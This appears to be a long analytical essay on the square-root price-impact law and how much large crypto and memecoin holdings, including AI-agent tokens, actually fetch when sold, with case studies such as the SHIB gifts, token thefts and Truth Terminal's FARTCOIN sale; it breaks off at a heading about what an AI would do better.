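In the formula I = Yσ√(Q/V), I is the price impact, the fraction by which the price has moved by the end of the sale. Q is the quantity sold, and V is the quantity the whole market trades in a day. The daily volatility, σ, is the size of a typical day's price movement, and Y is a constant that is usually close to 1. If a token has a daily volatility of 10%, Y is 1, and someone sells 20% of the daily volume, the impact is 10% × √0.2, or about 4.5%.

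Because price impact grows with the square root of the amount sold, selling four times as much only doubles the impact. The speed of the sale hardly matters within normal limits. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, compare a trader who accounts for 0.1% of the market's volume while selling with one who sells the same total amount at 1%. The second finishes ten times sooner, but both move the price by about the same amount. Under a simpler model, in which each trade pushes the price by a fixed amount that then fades, the faster sale would be about three times as costly.

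Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. One intuition, described in *The "double" square-root law* (2025), is that a falling price meets more and more resistance from buyers. Suppose the amount people want to buy at each price is proportional to how far that price is below the starting price. The total they have bought by the time the price has fallen by d is then proportional to d², so the fall is proportional to the square root of the amount sold. But Bouchaud and colleagues point out that the best-known model of this kind produces the law only when the seller makes up a large share of trading, whereas the data show it when the share is small.

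Bonart proposes another explanation. Traders quickly exploit any predictable pattern in prices, so prices move roughly like a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this would require traders in an anonymous market to work out which trades came from the same person. They favor a mechanical explanation based on the volumes that buyers and sellers must match. Because researchers haven't agreed on a cause, the main reason to expect the law to hold in a new market is that it has held in others.

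### Valuing a holding by what it would sell for

The seller's proportional loss is smaller than the price impact I, because the early pieces sell at higher prices than the last one. *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer, 2012) accounts for this by replacing marked value with an estimate of proceeds. If p₀ is the price before the sale, the price after the first q units is p₀(1 − I√(q/Q)). The average of √(q/Q) over the whole sale of Q units is two thirds, which gives the following formula:

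Impact-adjusted value = p₀Q(1 − ⅔I)

In the example above, the 4.5% impact becomes a 3% loss. Selling a holding with a marked value of $1 million, in a token that trades $5 million a day, would bring in about $970,000 on average. Any single sale could bring in quite a different amount, because the token's price moves by about 10% on a typical day for reasons unrelated to the seller.

Caccioli and colleagues mainly studied investors who borrow to buy assets, and who can look solvent at marked prices when a sale would not cover their debts. They estimated the impact of selling some very large positions, using market data mostly from early 2008. One was a Microsoft holding worth ten days of trading volume, or roughly 5% of the company. Selling it at a fifth of the market's volume would take fifty trading days. The estimated price impact was 6.3%, which means a loss of about 4% of the holding's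 marked value. The stranger who sold LOBSTAR had also received 5% of the supply, and reportedly lost 91% of its marked value.

The Microsoft estimate may be too low. Bouchaud and colleagues write that researchers typically observe the square-root law for sales of up to about a tenth of a day's volume, and the Microsoft sale is a hundred times that size. Caccioli and colleagues warn that in a very long sale the impact eventually grows in proportion to the amount sold. But even if the true loss were several times larger, the owner of 5% of Microsoft would keep most of the marked value.

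### Tests of the law and its limits

The most thorough test of the square-root law is Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify the account behind every order. They grouped each trader's consecutive orders in the same direction into metaorders, then measured the exponent separately for each stock, where 0.5 means an exact square root. The average across 2,299 measurements was 0.489, and the results varied from stock to stock by about as much as chance alone would produce. The study left out thinly traded stocks because it required more than 100,000 metaorders per stock.

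In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) found that a square-root curve fitted the price impact of trading in Apple's shares better than a straight line or a logarithm. This evidence is more limited because the study covers one stock and Vasaikar had to guess which anonymous trades belonged together.

Results from crypto markets are mixed. Donier and Bonart reconstructed more than a million metaorders from bitcoin trading on Mt. Gox between 2011 and 2013. They again found an exponent of about 0.5, across order sizes that differed by a factor of 10,000, and a Y of about 0.9. Mt. Gox was a primitive market with high fees and few professional traders, so the result suggests that the law doesn't depend on sophisticated participants.

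A much larger study of a modern exchange, *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026), did not find that price impact grows with the square root of order size. It covered 199 markets on Hyperliquid, a decentralized exchange with an order book, between July 2025 and March 2026. Traders there can announce a large order in advance and have the exchange execute it in regular slices. For 465,000 of these orders, impact grew with order size raised to the power of about 0.32. For 4.3 million large orders that traders had split up without announcing them, no single exponent fitted: impact barely changed with size among small orders, rose among medium ones and leveled off among the largest.

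On Hyperliquid, the square-root law would have overstated the cost of many sales. For an order of 1% of daily volume in a market with 10% volatility, the law with Y = 1 gives an impact of 1%, while Barone and Lillo's fitted curves give about 0.4% for announced orders and 0.6% for other orders. But these curves are weak evidence about the effect of selling millions of dollars' worth of a token itself, because the trades were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a token's price without requiring the trader to own it, and the median order was under $10,000.

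The law also fails for small orders and very large ones. *Trading with market resistance and concave price impact* (2026) notes that the impact of small orders is roughly proportional to their size. For large sales, Caccioli and colleagues restrict the law to cases where the impact is below about 20% and the seller accounts for no more than about a fifth of trading. Beyond that, bids disappear faster than new ones arrive, and the impact can be much larger than the formula gives. Donier and Bonart saw this happen on Mt. Gox when one trader made up nearly all of the volume.

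A new memecoin can break all these conditions at once. SolanaFloor reports $42 million of LOBSTAR trading within 24 hours, about 95 times the marked value of the gift. Even with an assumed daily volatility of 100%, the law would give an impact of only 10% and a loss of 7%. But the recipient sold within minutes, and some of that volume came later, from people who had read about the sale. Caccioli and colleagues recommend averaging volume and volatility over a long period, perhaps six months, and leaving out the most recent week, but LOBSTAR was only a few days old. The day's trading volume helps only sellers who can wait for buyers, and someone who has to sell such a token at once can get no more than the money in its pools.

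## How much of their paper value have tokens fetched when sold?

Sellers of large token holdings have received from about 75% of the paper value to less than 0.1%. Some of the evidence comes from simulated sales, which cover thousands of tokens but assume that no new buyers appear. The rest comes from real sales, which are too few and too unusual to average.

### Simulated sales on three blockchains

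The broadest measurement comes from Li's study, the source of the ELEVATE example. It uses a snapshot from midnight UTC on October 1, 2026, covering about 109,000 liquidity pools on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, each with at least $1,000 of liquidity, and the order books of 12 centralized exchanges. Li grouped the tokens by the hub token that sets their dollar price, then simulated selling the same share of the supply of every token in a group at once. The program split each sale into chunks and sent each chunk along the best path it found of at most four trades.

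| Hub token and blockchain | Tokens in the group | Combined market cap | Share of marked value received when selling 1% of supply | When selling 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ether, Ethereum | 3,317 | $167.1 billion | 16.5% | 2.37% |
| Ether, Base | 1,408 | $43.9 billion | 5.89% | 1.21% |
| BNB, BNB Smart Chain | 3,602 | $79.1 billion | 8.18% | 1.48% |
| VIRTUAL, Base | 273 | $271 million | 50.1% | 15.7% |
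| ZORA, Base | 24 | $1.54 million | 94.6% | 72.5% |

For the first group, 1% of supply had a marked value of $1.67 billion and sold for about $276 million. Selling 10% brought in about $396 million, only 44% more, because the first 1% had already used up most of the money buyers were offering.

These percentages describe whole groups and may be far from what a typical token would fetch. A token with a market cap of several billion dollars and almost no liquidity adds billions to its group's paper value but almost nothing to the proceeds. Nearly half of the first group's market cap was in pools where no trade had moved the price for 24 hours. A holder could probably get much more than 16.5% of paper value for an actively traded token, and much less for an abandoned one.

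The VIRTUAL group is the most relevant to AI agents. Virtuals is a platform on Base where people launch tokens tied to AI agents, and it prices them in its own token, VIRTUAL. The average token in the group had a market cap of about $1 million. A tenth of its supply was therefore worth about $100,000 on paper, but selling that tenth in the simulation brought in less than $16,000 on average. That would pay for some computing time, but it is far less than the fortunes reported in headlines.

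Li treats the simulated proceeds as lower bounds, since a better choice of trades might bring in more. The snapshot also can't capture responses to a real sale, when some traders would cancel their bids, others would place new ones, and depositors might add money to the pools or take it out. The simulation is therefore a reasonable guide to selling everything within minutes, but a poor one to selling over several weeks. It also leaves out Solana, the blockchain on which GOAT, LOBSTAR and the Trump token trade.

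### Sharing a hub token's market

Someone who wants dollars for an agent token usually has to sell it for VIRTUAL first, then sell the VIRTUAL for a stablecoin. Each sale has its own price impact. The second sale also involves what Li calls exit sharing, because holders of VIRTUAL and of 272 other agent tokens may need the same market.

Suppose a hub token's only market is a constant-product pool with $100,000 on its dollar side. Ten holders of different memecoins have each exchanged their coins for hub tokens marked at $20,000. By the pool formula, one holder selling alone would get about $16,700. If all ten sell, they get about $66,700 in total, or under $6,700 each. Adding up ten separate estimates of $16,700 would give $167,000, which is more than the $100,000 in the pool.

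Li also calculates a ceiling on what a group of tokens can bring in, using a method for finding the greatest flow through a network of pipes. A pool can pay out no more than it holds, and an order book no more than its bids. The total can't exceed the capacity of the narrowest set of connections between the tokens and dollars, however deep the other pools are. This method gives the $99,700 ceiling for ELEVATE and the ten Ethereum tokens priced through it. On Base, another ten tokens with a combined market cap of $367 million depend on a version of ELEVATE that can be exchanged for only about $16,000.

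The figures are even more extreme on BNB Smart Chain, where 48 tokens with a combined market cap of $23.5 billion get their prices through tokens whose programs block sales. The ceiling for the whole set is $157,000. Apart from those 48, tokens priced through small hubs and marked at more than 100 times their ceiling make up between 0.5% and 2.9% of market cap on each blockchain, so most paper wealth in crypto doesn't depend on tokens as weak as ELEVATE.

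In ordinary conditions, exit sharing matters less than the thinness of each token's own market. Selling 1% of all the agent tokens together brought in only 0.5% less than selling the same tokens separately, and selling 10% brought in 5.8% less. But if VIRTUAL's own holders sell 10% of VIRTUAL at the same time, the holders of agent tokens lose a further 82.8% of what separate sales would bring. Together, these losses leave them with about 2% of the marked value. Both groups would probably sell at once if investors lost faith in Virtuals, so an agent that waited for a crisis before selling could get very little for its tokens.

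Hub tokens can also raise marked values while a market is growing. Buyers of agent tokens have to buy VIRTUAL first, which raises VIRTUAL's price and the dollar price of every token priced through it. Li measured this effect hourly for the period before the exchange Binance listed perpetual futures on VIRTUAL in December 2024. When buyers put an amount equal to 0.01% of VIRTUAL's supply into the agent tokens' pools, VIRTUAL's price rose by 0.68% on average. Li cautions that attention to the platform may have drawn buyers to both VIRTUAL and the agent tokens.

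A weekend in August 2026 provides a clearer case. Memecoin buyers took up large amounts of a token that tracks GLD, a gold fund, and whose issuer creates new units only on weekdays. By Li's measure, the token's price reached $1,382, compared with $409 at Friday's close, and stayed high until Monday. The displayed value of a wallet of memecoins priced in that token could have more than tripled over the weekend without anyone offering more of the token for them.

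### Billion-dollar memecoins and tokens nobody can sell

Mongardini and Mei found a similar gap by comparing market caps with liquidity. They report that 88.1% of the 47 memecoins with market caps above $1 billion in October 2024 had liquidity below 0.1% of market cap. Sellers can take out only half of that liquidity, so all the holders of such a coin together could get less than $1 from its pools for every $2,000 of market cap.

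The exceptions include the memecoins that most people have heard of. Dogecoin had a market cap of $53 billion, Shiba Inu $15 billion and Pepe $8 billion, and Mongardini and Mei regard these values as legitimate. A token with a billion-dollar market cap may therefore have a large, active market or almost none.

Tokens programmed to stop holders from selling, known as honeypots, are worthless to those holders even when their trading pools contain plenty of money. Naviglio, Tarantelli and Lillo (2025), in *A Sea of Coins*, examined 17,194 tokens launched on the decentralized exchange Uniswap between October 10 and December 2, 2024. They counted a token as a honeypot if either of two security services ever flagged it, and about 88% qualified. The share might be lower under a stricter test, such as requiring both services to agree.

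Naviglio and colleagues then simulated a trader who bought a little of each token after its sixtieth trade and sold once the price had risen enough. The trader appeared to make a profit of 2,180 ether after spending 140. But 2,164 ether of that profit, over 99%, came from honeypots, including 1,056 from a single token. Part of the remaining 16 ether was also unrealistic, because it depended on selling just when a trading bot had briefly pushed the price up, which an ordinary trader could rarely have done. An agent that picked new tokens by their displayed gains would mostly hold honeypots.

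### What real sales have brought in

The table compares five holdings with documented proceeds. The marked values use prices from before or around the time of the gift or theft.

| Holding | Marked value | Proceeds | Share received | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIB given to the Future of Life Institute, 2021 | $665.8 million | about $500 million | 75% | Not reported |
| SHIB given to India's Crypto Relief fund, 2021 | $1.02 billion | $463.9 million | 45% | About four months |
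| LOBSTAR sent by mistake, 2026 | about $440,000 | about $40,000 | 9% | About 15 minutes |
| PAID tokens created by a thief, 2021 | about $160 million | about $3 million | 2% | Less than a day |
| Tokens taken from Poly Network, 2023 | $34–42 billion | $10.1 million | 0.02–0.03% | Less than two days |

### The SHIB gifts

The two best results come from the same memecoin. The anonymous creator of Shiba Inu (SHIB) had sent half of its supply to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, apparently for publicity. Strangers later filled Truth Terminal's wallet for much the same reason. In May 2021, Buterin gave some of the tokens to Crypto Relief, a fund for Covid aid in India, and some to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He destroyed most of the rest.

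Buterin did not expect the gifts to raise much. "After you sell $1 million worth you're gonna crash it," he said on a podcast the following month, as DL News' *Vitalik’s $1bn crypto maze* reports. He had already sold some memecoins himself. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens* reports that he ended up with 15,719 ether, worth about $63 million, of which 13,291 came from withdrawing ether from liquidity pools. His sales of SHIB and two other memecoins brought in only the remaining 2,400 or so, worth roughly $10 million.

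InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift to FLI at $665.8 million. Buterin expected it to fetch $10 million to $25 million, but it sold for about $500 million, at least twenty times as much. This is the strongest evidence that memecoin wealth is not imaginary, so the figures are worth checking against the institute's accounts.

ProPublica's summary of FLI's tax filings, *Future Of Life Institute*, lists contributions of $670.5 million in 2021 and losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90 million in 2022. Losses like these would appear if FLI had recorded the tokens at their marked value and then sold them for less. The gift brought in about $542 million if SHIB caused only the 2021 loss, or about $452 million if it caused both. This check is rough because the summary doesn't list SHIB separately, but the range includes the reported $500 million. FLI's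 expenses rose from $16 million in 2021 to $379 million in 2022, so much of the money was evidently spendable.

Crypto Relief's sale is better documented. Wintermute, a market maker (a firm that continually offers to buy and sell), sold the fund's 50.7 trillion SHIB in several batches on centralized and decentralized exchanges. DL News saw a receipt for $463.9 million in the stablecoin USDC. Evgeny Gaevoy, Wintermute's chief executive, told DL News that the firm could hope to get at most about half of the marked value.

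The price fell sharply during the sale. At the time of the gift, a trillion SHIB was marked at about $20 million. Wintermute sold the first 5 trillion in late May for $82.9 million, or $16.6 million per trillion, according to Circle's *How Wintermute is using USDC to convert crypto into life-saving equipment*. AMBCrypto reported that the last 10.1 trillion brought in $76.2 million, or $7.5 million per trillion.

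Wintermute's selling may not have caused all of the shortfall. Circle, which issues USDC, notes that the whole crypto market was crashing during the first batch, so even SHIB holders who sold nothing may have suffered much of the same loss.

The 45% also depends on which day's price is used to calculate the paper value. Financial Advisor's *Ethereum Founder's $1 Billion Gift Rocks Shiba Coin Traders* calculated that 50 trillion SHIB would have been worth almost $2 billion at prices from the Monday of that week. By that measure, the fund received about 23%. According to Finbold's *Official*, the gift set off a 50% drop in the price. Traders may have sold as soon as they learned that a charity held 5% of the supply and would want dollars for it. The tokens of a holder known to need cash can therefore lose value before the holder sells any.

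Turning the proceeds into aid was also slow. Nearly two years later, only $58 million had reached charities, partly because of India's rules on foreign donations, and $274 million remained in the fund's crypto wallets.

### Thefts of tokens that could not be sold

White's newsletter mentions hackers who stole tokens reported as worth $166 million and could cash out only 2% of that. The details match the attack on PAID Network, a crypto project, on March 5, 2021. The attacker obtained the key controlling the PAID token's program and used it to create about 59.5 million tokens. The Block's *Crypto project PAID exploited, attacker gains over 2,000 ETH* (2021) reports that the attacker then sold about 2.5 million of them in 13 transactions, for ether worth roughly $3 million. *An attacker steals $3 million from the PAID Network*, an entry on White's website Web3 Is Going Just Great, reports that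 the token's price fell from about $2.86 to $0.32.

White attributes the 2% to the price crash caused by the attacker's own sales, but that is only part of the explanation, because the attacker never sold most of the tokens. *Explained*, by the security firm Halborn, says the PAID team blocked trading between the token and ether after the first 2.5 million were sold. In a statement quoted by ForkLog, the team said it had "pulled liquidity", meaning it took its money out of the pool.

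The attacker sold tokens with a marked value of about $7.2 million and received more than 40% of that. But the team's intervention probably didn't cost the attacker much. If all 13 sales went through one constant-product pool, the formula implies that the pool held a little over $5 million in ether. Selling all 59.5 million tokens would then have brought in about $5 million, or 3% of their marked value. By that estimate, White is right that the attacker could never have obtained the $166 million.

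The gap was far larger at Poly Network, whose bridge locks tokens on one blockchain and issues claims on them on another. In July 2023, an attacker made the bridge issue unbacked tokens. The Block's *Attacker pockets $10 million from Poly Network security attack* (2023) reports that the attacker's wallet displayed more than $34 billion, while CertiK's *Poly Network Incident Analysis* puts the figure at more than $42 billion. The attacker exchanged a small part of the tokens for 5,196 ether, worth about $10.1 million.

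Over $34 billion of the tokens were issued on a small blockchain called Metis as claims on BNB and on BUSD, a dollar stablecoin. BNB and BUSD themselves were easy to sell, but Metis confirmed that nobody there was offering to buy these claims. A wallet program that looks up a token's usual price by name can therefore misprice even a token labeled as a dollar.

Creating more tokens doesn't help a thief once the trading pools are empty. The Defiant's *Hacker Mints 5.4 Trillion Tokens in StakeDAO Exploit, Nets $91K* reports that in May 2026 an attacker created 5.4 trillion tokens of Stake DAO, a crypto lending and savings project, and exchanged some of them for about $91,000 in ether.

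Thieves do better when the token has a larger market. In September 2025, an attacker created billions of tokens of UXLINK, a social media project that describes itself as AI-powered. The tokens were worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper, but the attacker got about $28 million, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *UXLINK exploited for around $28 million, then hacker gets phished*. The attacker then apparently lost 542 million of the remaining tokens to a scam, perhaps while rushing to sell before the price fell further or exchanges froze the tokens. The second thief apparently couldn't sell them either.

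### The Trump token

The issuers of a memecoin can do better than thieves because they can sell while the public is eager to buy. In March 2025, the Financial Times estimated that the people behind the Trump token had taken in about $350 million, $314 million of it from selling tokens and the rest from trading fees. The table leaves out this case because the share of paper value they received depends on the token's price at the time of each sale, which changed by the hour.

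The estimate supports White's objection to the fully diluted valuations, which assumed more than $40 billion in new money, over 100 times what the issuers had taken in. But it also shows how much money a token's creators can raise within two months. An AI that could attract similar attention would not need to sell the tokens it kept, because the initial sales would already have brought in hundreds of millions of dollars. The Trump token had an incoming president's fame behind it, though, and few other issuers have anything comparable. The median memecoin in Mongardini and Mei's data had a market cap of $4,100.

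### Why the results vary so much

The main difference between the SHIB sales and the poor results is the number of buyers. SHIB's price had risen more than 11,000% in the month before the gifts, and The Block links similar tokens' jumps at the time to recent exchange listings. A listing on a large exchange brings in customers who would never use a liquidity pool, and market makers who place bids. Buterin's expectation of $10 million to $25 million may have been reasonable for the money already in the market, but it didn't include the buyers who would arrive over the following months.

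The gifts may have attracted buyers, as the publicity about the LOBSTAR mistake did. Eric Wall, a crypto trader, told DL News that people now put money into SHIB because of its connection to Buterin.

Wintermute could wait months for such buyers because the charity owned the tokens openly and nobody was trying to stop the sale. The LOBSTAR recipient could have waited too but didn't. The PAID attacker couldn't wait, because buyers had good reason to leave once they heard about the theft and the team was about to close the market. No amount of time would have helped the Poly Network attacker sell the tokens on Metis, because nobody wanted them.

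These cases can't show how much each factor contributes, because SHIB had a large exchange market, a rush of new buyers and a patient professional seller all at once, while most of the thieves had none of these. The cases are also not a random sample, since journalists write about the largest gifts and the strangest thefts. Li's simulation covers thousands of ordinary tokens but leaves out any buyers who might arrive later.

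Waiting for those buyers also exposes the seller to swings in the rest of the crypto market. Li found that changes in ether's price accounted for 77% of the daily variation in the combined market cap of tokens priced through it on Ethereum. When ether fell by 10% or more, these tokens' dollar prices fell almost as much, though their prices in ether hardly changed. For the agent tokens on Virtuals, the dollar price of VIRTUAL, their hub token, accounted for 62% of the variation. An agent that sold such a token over several months could lose much of its paper value to a fall in ether or VIRTUAL, even if its own sales had no effect on the price.

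## Which selling and borrowing methods raise the proceeds, and what limits them?

A large holder has six lawful ways to raise more than an immediate sale would: selling in pieces, finding a private buyer, borrowing against the tokens, hedging with futures, depositing the tokens in a pool, and attracting new buyers. Most of these help the holder reach money that people are already prepared to pay or lend, and the main way to increase that amount is to attract new buyers through publicity.

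### Selling in pieces

Someone who sells everything at once pays a high but predictable cost. Someone who sells a little each day gives buyers time to arrive, but the price may fall in the meantime for unrelated reasons. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, set out how to weigh the two. The seller chooses the schedule that minimizes

E + λV

Here E is the expected cost of selling, measured against the marked value at the start, and V is the variance of that cost. The constant λ measures how much the seller dislikes uncertainty. If λ is zero, the best schedule sells equal pieces over all the available time. The larger λ is, the more the seller should sell early.

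In their worked example, an investor has five days to sell a million shares at $50 each. The market trades five million shares a day, and the price typically moves by 1.9% in a day. Their formulas give these results:

| Schedule | Expected cost | Typical deviation from it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the first day | $2.56 million | None in the model |
| 46% on the first day, then less each day | $0.91 million | $0.60 million |
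| Equal pieces over five days | $0.66 million | $1.04 million |

Selling in equal pieces saves about $1.9 million on average, but an ordinary run of bad days could erase half the saving. The middle schedule is the best for the λ that Almgren and Chriss choose. Its pace depends mainly on the asset's volatility and liquidity and on the seller's caution, so a longer deadline would barely change it.

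Selling slowly is much riskier with memecoins. When a holder sells many equal pieces over T days, the proceeds typically deviate from the marked value by roughly the daily volatility times √(T/3). For a token with a daily volatility of 10%, that is about 45% of the marked value over a 60-day sale.

The model also assumes that buyers come back after each piece is sold. If they don't, the seller takes the risk of waiting and gains nothing. Selling equal pieces at regular times also makes it easier for others to guess the next sale. *No Place to Hide* (2026) describes bots on the Base blockchain that profited at the expense of traders with regular habits, apparently by predicting their trades rather than seeing them in advance.

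### Finding a private buyer

In a private sale, the seller transfers the tokens directly to one buyer at an agreed price, so the sale uses up no bids in the public market. But a buyer who plans to resell the tokens soon won't pay more than they expect them to fetch there. To get more, the seller needs a buyer who wants to keep the tokens or has some other reason to help.

Other investors can have a reason to help a struggling borrower. CoinDesk's *DeFi Giant Curve Roiled as Founder's Loans Get Liquidated; CRV Slides 30%* (2024) describes a rescue in 2023, when loans backed by CRV, the token of the decentralized exchange Curve, were close to failing. Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, and others bought millions of dollars' worth of CRV at a discount to prevent losses from spreading to other crypto projects.

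Truth Terminal's team sold most of its FARTCOIN this way in January 2025. According to Vasileva, 15 million tokens left the wallet, and the buyer was obliged to hold them long term. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey required the tokens to be "held responsibly".

The price still fell 13% in the 24 hours after the sale became known, according to *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* (Amaral, 2025). Memecoins often move that much in a day, so the news may not have caused all of the drop. The wallet still held about 5.1 million FARTCOIN, worth $7.4 million at $1.45 each, and a 13% drop would have taken about $1.1 million off their market value.

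The $25 million in Amaral's headline looks like the tokens' market value before the price fell, and may not be what the buyer paid. A 13% fall to $1.45 implies an earlier price of about $1.67, and 15 million tokens at that price come to $25 million. The buyer had reason to ask for a discount, because promising to hold the tokens meant bearing the price risk that Almgren and Chriss's slow seller bears.

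Other FARTCOIN holders had to trust the buyer to keep the promise and Ayrey's team not to sell the remaining tokens on the open market. A private sale depends on this kind of trust and on someone wanting to buy the token in bulk. FARTCOIN was unusually liquid for a memecoin. Truth Terminal's team made no such deal for BORI, the wallet's most valuable holding on paper, and Vasileva expected the project to keep its BORI.

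### Borrowing against the tokens

A holder can also deposit tokens as collateral and borrow stablecoins. If the token price rises, the holder can repay the loan and keep the gain. If it falls far enough, the lender sells the tokens, but the holder keeps the borrowed stablecoins.

*Vault as a credit instrument* (Zbandut and Goldstein, 2026) describes how lending programs on blockchains protect the depositors whose money they lend. Each loan must be worth less than its collateral. The program gets the collateral's price from a data feed and automatically has the collateral sold if the price drops below a threshold. How much the lender recovers depends on how much collateral is for sale and how deep the market is.

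A careful lender should therefore lend less than the tokens would fetch in a forced sale, leaving a further margin in case the price falls first. Under the pool formula, selling the LOBSTAR holding would have raised 25% of its marked value, so a careful lender would have lent less than that. By this reasoning, a loan brings in more than an immediate sale only if the lender overvalues the collateral or expects to sell it slowly.

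Caccioli and colleagues worked out when a borrower can no longer get out of debt by selling. They define leverage as the marked value of the holding divided by the owner's equity, which is the marked value minus the debt. Someone with tokens marked at $900 and a debt of $800 has equity of $100 and leverage of 9. The borrower fails if

leverage × I > 3/2

where I is the price impact of selling the whole holding. The result follows from their formula for impact-adjusted value. Selling everything brings in a fraction 1 − ⅔I of the marked value, and the debt is a fraction 1 − 1/leverage of it. The proceeds cover the debt only if ⅔I is no larger than 1/leverage. A borrower with leverage of 9 therefore fails if the impact exceeds about 17%. For the Microsoft holding in their study, the critical leverage is about 25. For credit default swaps, thinly traded contracts that insure against a borrower's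 default, it is about 7.5.

Selling assets to repay a loan also always raises the borrower's leverage at first. The first sales push down the price of everything the borrower still holds, which reduces equity faster than the sales reduce the holding. In one of Caccioli and colleagues' examples, leverage starts at 9 and more than doubles, although the borrower could have repaid the whole debt by selling everything. A lender who looks only at marked prices might call in the loan halfway through the sale.

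Michael Egorov, the founder of Curve, was forced to sell on a large scale in June 2024. Haig reports in *Michael Egorov Promises To Develop Curve Amid Accusations Of Elaborate Cash-Out* that Egorov had borrowed $95.7 million in stablecoins against $141 million of CRV. His leverage was therefore about 3, for which the formula gives a critical impact of 48%. The formula is reliable only up to about 20%, so it is safer to compare the debt with the likely proceeds. The debt was 68% of the CRV's marked value, so the lenders would lose money if the CRV sold for less than that.

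CRV's price then fell by 20% in a day, and the lending programs began selling. Egorov lost more than 100 million CRV, and at one point the price was down 30%. In a statement quoted by CoinDesk, he wrote that his positions were "too large for markets to handle" and had left $10 million of bad debt (loans that the collateral did not cover). Within hours, he said he had repaid 93% and would repay the rest.

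Egorov may still have done as well as he would have by selling. Eric Conner, an Ethereum developer whom Haig quotes, pointed out that Egorov got about $100 million from a $140 million position, and thought a market sale would have brought similar prices and angered the community. The podcast host Anthony Sassano replied that Egorov had passed the losses on to the community instead. The money was evidently spendable, since the analytics firm Lookonchain said Egorov had "already cashed out and bought a mansion in 2023".

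At 68% of marked value, Egorov's loan raised proportionally more than most of the token sales with known proceeds. But he could get it because CRV was an established token that many trading pools used. An agent with an obscure memecoin would first have to find a lender willing to accept it as collateral.

### Hedging with futures

Futures can remove much of the risk of selling slowly. Suppose a holder has tokens worth $1 million at the market price and sells perpetual futures of the same value. If the price falls by 20%, the tokens lose $200,000 and the futures gain about as much, so the holder can sell the tokens over several weeks without worrying much about the price.

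The hedge requires cash, however. If the price rises by 20%, the holder loses $200,000 on the futures and has to cover the loss in dollars or stablecoins, while the matching gain on the tokens is unrealized. An agent whose wealth is all in one token may not have that cash, in which case the exchange would close the position.

Opening the hedge also causes slippage. In *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)*, Sepper (2026) calculated the cost of selling a tenth of each token's outstanding contracts on Hyperliquid in October 2025.

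| Token | Size of sale | Slippage | Slippage adjusted for reliance on few traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | $218 million | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| Ether | $184.7 million | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| Dogecoin | $28.7 million | 1.47% | 1.70% |
| WIF, a memecoin | $3.4 million | 6.24% | 24.38% |

The last column adds a penalty for markets where a few traders supply most of the bids and offers. Bitcoin's market was as spread out as one with 47 equal-sized traders, but WIF's was like a market with only two, where losing one would remove about half the liquidity. The 24% therefore estimates the cost in bad conditions, not the usual cost. All these figures are rough because Sepper's tables give conflicting counts of the tokens in each size class.

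WIF is also one of the larger memecoins. Sepper's data cover 184 tokens with actively traded futures, while Mongardini and Mei tracked more than 20,000 memecoins. So most memecoin holders probably can't hedge directly. They could sell futures on ether or SOL instead, which would protect them against a fall in the whole crypto market but not against a loss of interest in their own token.

A hedge can also disappear in a crash. On October 10, 2025, falling prices forced Hyperliquid to close $2.1 billion of positions. Orders within 1% of the market price had shrunk from $1.12 billion to $284 million over the preceding 36 hours. The losing traders' collateral and the exchange's insurance fund did not cover all the losses, so the exchange also forcibly closed profitable positions. A token holder could have lost a hedge this way while the price was still falling.

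### Depositing the tokens in a pool

A holder can deposit tokens in a pool instead of selling to it. In pools where depositors choose a price range, the holder can deposit only the memecoin, in a range above the current price. The pool then sells the tokens gradually as buyers push the price up through that range.

If the whole deposit sells, the average price is the square root of the product of the lowest and highest prices in the range. Suppose a holder deposits 100,000 tokens to sell at prices between $1 and $4. By the time the price reaches $4, the tokens have sold for an average of $2, or $200,000 in total, plus a share of the trading fees. These sales slow the price's rise but don't push it down.

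The method fails when there are too few buyers. If the price drops below $1, the pool sells nothing. If the price rises to $4 and then falls back to $1, the pool uses the $200,000 to buy the tokens back, unless the holder withdraws the money before the price falls.

Issuers can use the method on a large scale because their tokens cost them nothing to create. White published a transcript of a call in which a speaker says that someone at a memecoin project sent treasury tokens to the speaker's co-founder to place in pools on the exchange Meteora. The speaker puts the amount at "like $100 million or something like that". This is one person's recollection, and it isn't clear whether the figure is the tokens' marked value or the money buyers paid.

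### Attracting buyers

AI personas have been most successful at publicity. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* credits Truth Terminal's endorsements with some of GOAT's success. Before GOAT existed, the bot told Andreessen that it might launch a token and sell it only to people who had engaged with it enough. According to The Defiant, users then started replying to the bot in the hope of qualifying, though the replies became less frequent before GOAT appeared.

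Publicity raises the proceeds by attracting buyers, who add money to the pools. In a constant-product pool, the price rises with the square of the money on the dollar side, so doubling that money quadruples the price. For the LOBSTAR holding, the formula gave proceeds of about $112,000 from a pool with $150,000 on its dollar side. If new buyers put in another $150,000, the holding's marked value quadruples to $1.77 million and the proceeds rise to about $256,000.

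The holder could therefore collect $144,000 of the $150,000 that the new buyers had spent. Publicity makes the holder richer, but it also makes the displayed balance more misleading, because the proceeds as a share of the marked value would fall from 25% to less than 15%.

Human celebrities can raise a token's market cap faster than Truth Terminal did. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump token passed a market cap of $1 billion by midnight on launch day and $6.75 billion by the next morning, while GOAT took more than a week to reach $800 million. Still, very few people could promote a token to $800 million, and Truth Terminal did it as a chatbot only a few months old.

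The attention may not last, as the double-digit drop in The Block's headline suggests. The holder has to sell while people are still interested, but a well-known promoter who sells gives followers a reason to leave. Laws against price manipulation and misleading promotion also restrict what a holder may say and do while selling.

### What an AI would do better

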